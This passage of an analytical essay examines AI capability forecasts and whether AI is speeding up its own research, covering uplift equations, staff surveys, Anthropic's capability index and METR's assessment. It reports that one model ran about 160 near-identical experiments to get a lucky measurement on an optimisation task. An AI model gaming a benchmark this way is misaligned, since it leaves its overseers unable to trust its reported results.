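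On the RLI, models are no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer, unlike on METR's software tasks. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a professional does quickly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

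Physical work is changing more slowly still. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, they would take about 34 years to become able to do half of what remains. Robots can already do three quarters of physical tasks in at least some settings, but they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. Wider use therefore depends on price, which a better model doesn't necessarily lower. Fable 5.2's gain on RoboDojo may eventually speed up the change in physical work, but RoboDojo is a simulation.

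### Forecasts as a test of surprise

If new abilities were unpredictable, careful forecasts should miss them. Forecasts by panels of people have often been too low. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt scored predictions he had commissioned a year earlier. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored predictions from a tournament it had held in 2022. The tournament's participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

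In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use a trend model to predict scores for specific dates on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' Chatbot Arena ratings against release date. Chatbot Arena is a site where people choose between two models' answers. They then fitted an S-curve that converts a rating into a test score. On older data, the method's typical error was 9.5 points.

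| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's panel: best score on MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's panel: best score on MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Superforecasters: olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Specialists: olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-Bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | Nearly 80% in late 2025 |

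The last outcome comes from Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*. The forecast of 87% assumed the best available software around the model. Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% for a simple set-up, but companies' published scores don't fairly test that figure because the companies don't use the same set-up.

The trend model was therefore about 7 points too high, which is within its usual error, even though its data came almost entirely from before reasoning models and some of the team thought it would be too low. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the same work, adds a forecast that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Fable 5 had 93.9% in June, according to CodingFleet. The forecast, based on a line and an S-curve, was roughly right about when agents would come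 close to fully solving this test of software repair.

The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, is less informative. Its interval for reaching expert level runs from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost no outcome could have contradicted it.

Surveys of researchers also show surprise at AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a combined forecast of 2047 for when machines will have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The same question a year earlier had given 2060. Neither forecast can be checked yet, but respondents would have had little reason to move the date by 13 years if progress had matched their expectations.

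Consistent underestimates don't by themselves show that progress is accelerating in the sense of a rising growth rate. If a quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, a forecaster who always adds last year's gain will predict 3 instead of 4, 6 instead of 8, and 12 instead of 16. Each forecast is 25% too low, although the growth rate never changes. The MATH result may partly reflect this kind of error, since the best score was only about 7% when the panel made its forecast, and scores that low give little sign of how fast later scores will rise.

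Better evidence of acceleration comes from forecasts that already allowed for exponential growth and were still too low. Cotra's January 2026 estimate of task length was too low because growth had become faster than the older trend she relied on. Epoch AI's forecast for its index, however, has not been too low so far. GPT-6 Astra is inside the expected range and Fable 5.2 is at its edge.

The number of missed forecasts can also exaggerate the evidence. Steinhardt's panel and the tournament both asked about mathematics and exam questions, so one advance in training could make many predictions too low at once. The panel overestimated progress on only one of its four tests, and that test covered a different subject, the ability of image classifiers to resist pictures altered to fool them.

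## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this makes researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner and may make them faster still. In the extreme form of this feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, AI does the research with little or no human help. But the loop doesn't guarantee that progress accelerates, because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes compute even when the ideas come faster.

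### When the loop feeds itself

A simple equation shows what the outcome depends on. Let g be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

g = k · (S · U)^0.55 · X^0.45 / D

S is the number of researchers, U is the uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies each researcher's output), X is the compute available for experiments, D is the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and k is a constant. Kwa (2026), a METR note on research speed, takes the exponents from a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. With these exponents, doubling every researcher's output makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute makes it 1.37 times as fast.

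Suppose hiring and extra compute have been just enough to offset rising difficulty, so g is constant. If AI doubles researchers' output once, with no further gains, progress speeds up at first. But the faster pace uses up easy ideas sooner, so D rises faster and g drifts back towards its old value. The acceleration can last only if AI's boost to researchers' output keeps growing.

Whether the uplift grows fast enough depends on how quickly research gets harder. In two hypothetical cases, staff and compute are fixed, and each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 1.5 times as hard. If each doubling also triples the uplift, research becomes 3^0.55, or 1.83, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.5/1.83, or 0.82, times as long. If the uplift rises only 1.5-fold, the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long.

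| Doubling of efficiency | Uplift triples each time | Uplift rises 1.5-fold each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.8 months | 14.4 months |
| Third | 8.1 months | 17.3 months |
| Fourth | 6.6 months | 20.7 months |

Each doubling takes as long as the last if the uplift rises about 2.1-fold per doubling. Scarce compute can raise this break-even point. If progress depended more on experiments, with an exponent of 0.3 on researchers' output, tripling the uplift with each doubling would make research only 1.39 times as fast, and each doubling would take 8% longer than the last. Growth in compute lowers the break-even point. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6-fold a year.

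### How much uplift would double the pace

Researchers' output is only one input to efficiency, and efficiency is only one input to capability. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) estimates how much researchers' output must grow for a company's models to improve twice as fast as before. Suppose better methods supply 62% of progress and physical compute 38%. If compute keeps contributing 38 units a year, methods must contribute 162 instead of 62 to double the total, so they must improve 2.6 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for improving methods, researchers' output must be multiplied by the square of that figure, or about 7. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, and guesses that after months of faster progress the required multiple may be nearer 10.

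Other estimates differ widely from this one. Greenblatt's exponents imply that an uplift of 3.5 doubles the speed of research, excluding the contribution of larger training runs. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety document from April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff put their uplift at about 4. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40. That implies an exponent of about 0.19, at which a tenfold uplift would speed up progress 1.5-fold. Because these estimates differ so much, even a reliable figure for uplift would leave the pace of progress uncertain.

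### Staff estimates

No reliable figure exists for how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 2x from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average of 4x from Mythos Preview two months later. By November, according to Cotra, they were informally reporting about 12x.

People are poor judges of their own speed. Kwa recalls an experiment from early 2025 in which METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI explains part of that error. Anthropic's researchers are experienced, but Greenblatt still put the true uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 instead of 4, as Todd reports. An uplift of 1.6 would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

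METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A later survey, on whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, had 18 respondents. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

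A constant exaggeration would not affect the trend. If everyone overstated their uplift threefold, a rise from 2 to 12 would still be sixfold. However, the three figures come from surveys and informal reports in which different people may have answered different questions, so the increase is uncertain too.

### More code and more research

Companies can measure code output more easily than research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

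Kwa asks what the eightfold figure would mean if the new code were as good as the old. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, if code output rises by a factor M, the uplift is

U = M^β.

With β at one half, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. This result depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and writing. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have enough of it and move to other work, so an eightfold increase in code implies that AI has made coding enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed accounts for the same increase. Over a wide range of assumptions, the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

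The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at one half mainly because most people he asks find that reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

The quality of the code also matters. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. After correcting for this and for AI being less helpful with the most important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write low-value code that they would not have written before. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which other METR staff dispute. Using Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 2.5 would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

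*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) discusses three graphs that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of tokens had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is good evidence that more code doesn't automatically mean more experiments. Grendel1209 also reads it as evidence against a large AI-driven speed-up. That would follow if all experiments were equally informative, but the graphs don't measure how much researchers learn from each one. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute can't run many more experiments, but they may use AI to choose and design them better.

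### Models as researchers

Models have had mixed results when attempting research themselves. In a test described in Anthropic's system card, an early version of Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while Opus 4.6 found two. Mythos Preview also did very well on research tasks with a clear score. It made one piece of chip code run 399 times as fast, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work.

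Yet on a similar optimisation job inside the company, the same model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found them overstated. For some of the apparent discoveries, the model had competently carried out a plan that a person had specified.

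A model can speed up research without inventing methods, because researchers spend much of their time on execution. But the work it doesn't speed up limits the gain. If AI made half the work instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, research would be at most twice as fast.

### Anthropic's slope comparison

Another approach is to ignore the inputs and measure whether models are improving faster. Anthropic began doing this with Mythos Preview. It adapted Epoch AI's method to build the AECI, its own capability index, from the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. For each of its models, Anthropic takes the settings that score highest, and it keeps only the models that set a company record. It then divides the record's history at a chosen date, fits a straight line to each part and calculates

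slope ratio = points per year after the break ÷ points per year before it.

Anthropic tried three break dates, the releases of the three preceding models, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide because few models come after any of these dates, so a single strong model can look like a large change of pace. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above that trend. If the break is three months before the new model, scores rise 9.75 points in a quarter of a year, or 39 a year, and the ratio is 2.6. If the break is eight months before, scores rise 24 points a year and the ratio is 1.6.

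Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to test the model well, and Anthropic warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score. The company regards the ratio mainly as a way to rule out the possibility that AI is speeding up progress, which can't be true if capabilities are not improving faster.

In this case they were, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic kept the details secret. Any help from AI would also have had to come from earlier, weaker models, since Mythos Preview did not yet exist.

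### Todd's review of early 2026

Todd examined the same question from outside in spring 2026. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. But when others converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, it was roughly on trend. The two results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind its rivals, so its model could be far ahead of the company's own trend and still be roughly on trend for the industry's best models.

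Todd considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that help on all long tasks, and AI making researchers much faster. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large. No company can repeat such an increase every few months. He also noticed that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Better methods could explain the rise by making each chip more valuable, but so could demand for coding agents.

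He concluded that an acceleration might be starting but that it was too early to tell, and listed signs to watch for. Those signs were inconclusive in the following months. METR's tasks were too short to measure Mythos Preview reliably, and the best scores on Epoch AI's index stayed within the expected range until Claude Fable 5.2 reached the edge of that range in November.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

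From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

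AECI scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up on well-specified tasks were nearer 1.3 or 3. The result depends on which models the comparison includes. The second row below comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

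| Comparison | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| An earlier Anthropic estimate, without those models | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range over METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A third possibility is that the industry was already progressing quickly in the earlier period because of OpenAI, which would make any later speed-up smaller.

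METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else about 0.2, so Anthropic would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. That fits the timing, since the models available when the pace first rose were much weaker than today's. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

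Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying this information could help other developers move faster. Readers can see the AECI scores behind the 1.9 figure but must take the 80% figure largely on trust. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

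Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. The AECI's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether the speed-up is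 above or below two.

### A larger model, or reinforcement learning arriving late

Some readers accept the scores but not METR's account of them. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at the arrival of the Mythos models, which are larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and a steeper line after it. On this reading, the slope rose only 1.63-fold, or 1.69-fold if the faster pace began ten weeks after the first Mythos model. Epoch AI had also allowed for both a jump and a steeper line when it studied the 2024 break.

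A single jump followed by a return to the old pace could fit the released models, but the unreleased ones continue to improve too fast for that. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently. Hiring may have contributed, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mention it, and one calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher favors a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

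nostalgebraist's objection concerns the cause. If reinforcement learning (RL) doubled the industry's pace in 2024 and AI-assisted research doubled it again in 2025, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. They aren't, because the two doublings that nostalgebraist found happened at different companies. Anthropic had been slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, and after its own it was again slightly faster, so it caught up and took over the lead. The simplest explanation is that large-scale RL reached OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later.

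This explains the dates well, and it is consistent with METR's view that other factors helped in late 2025. It doesn't explain everything since, because Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, and RL doesn't affect pretraining loss. Larger training runs could explain the faster fall without any help from AI.

### Data that would separate the explanations

New AECI scores will do little to separate dprkay's reading from METR's, because dprkay's lines for the Mythos models rise 27 to 29 points a year and METR's recent trend rises 29. The two readings differ on how much of the gain in 2026 came from moving to a larger class of model. Anthropic could answer that by publishing each model's training compute and the date it finished training.

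Scores from several companies would test nostalgebraist's explanation better. If RL caused both breaks, OpenAI's pace should not double again unless something else changes. If AI-assisted research is the main cause at Anthropic, OpenAI should speed up a second time as its agents improve, and Anthropic's pace should keep rising. A developer that uses large-scale RL but has little access to strong coding agents would be an even better comparison.

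The most direct test would be to have randomly chosen research teams work without AI. METR could not run such a trial because developers now strongly dislike working without AI. A company might still be able to withhold only its newest model from some teams for a few months and compare how much compute each group's improvements save.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data. The compute figures would help show whether experiments are a bottleneck. The share of research that AI performs is harder to interpret, because AI could do nearly all the work at a company whose progress was still limited by the compute available for experiments.
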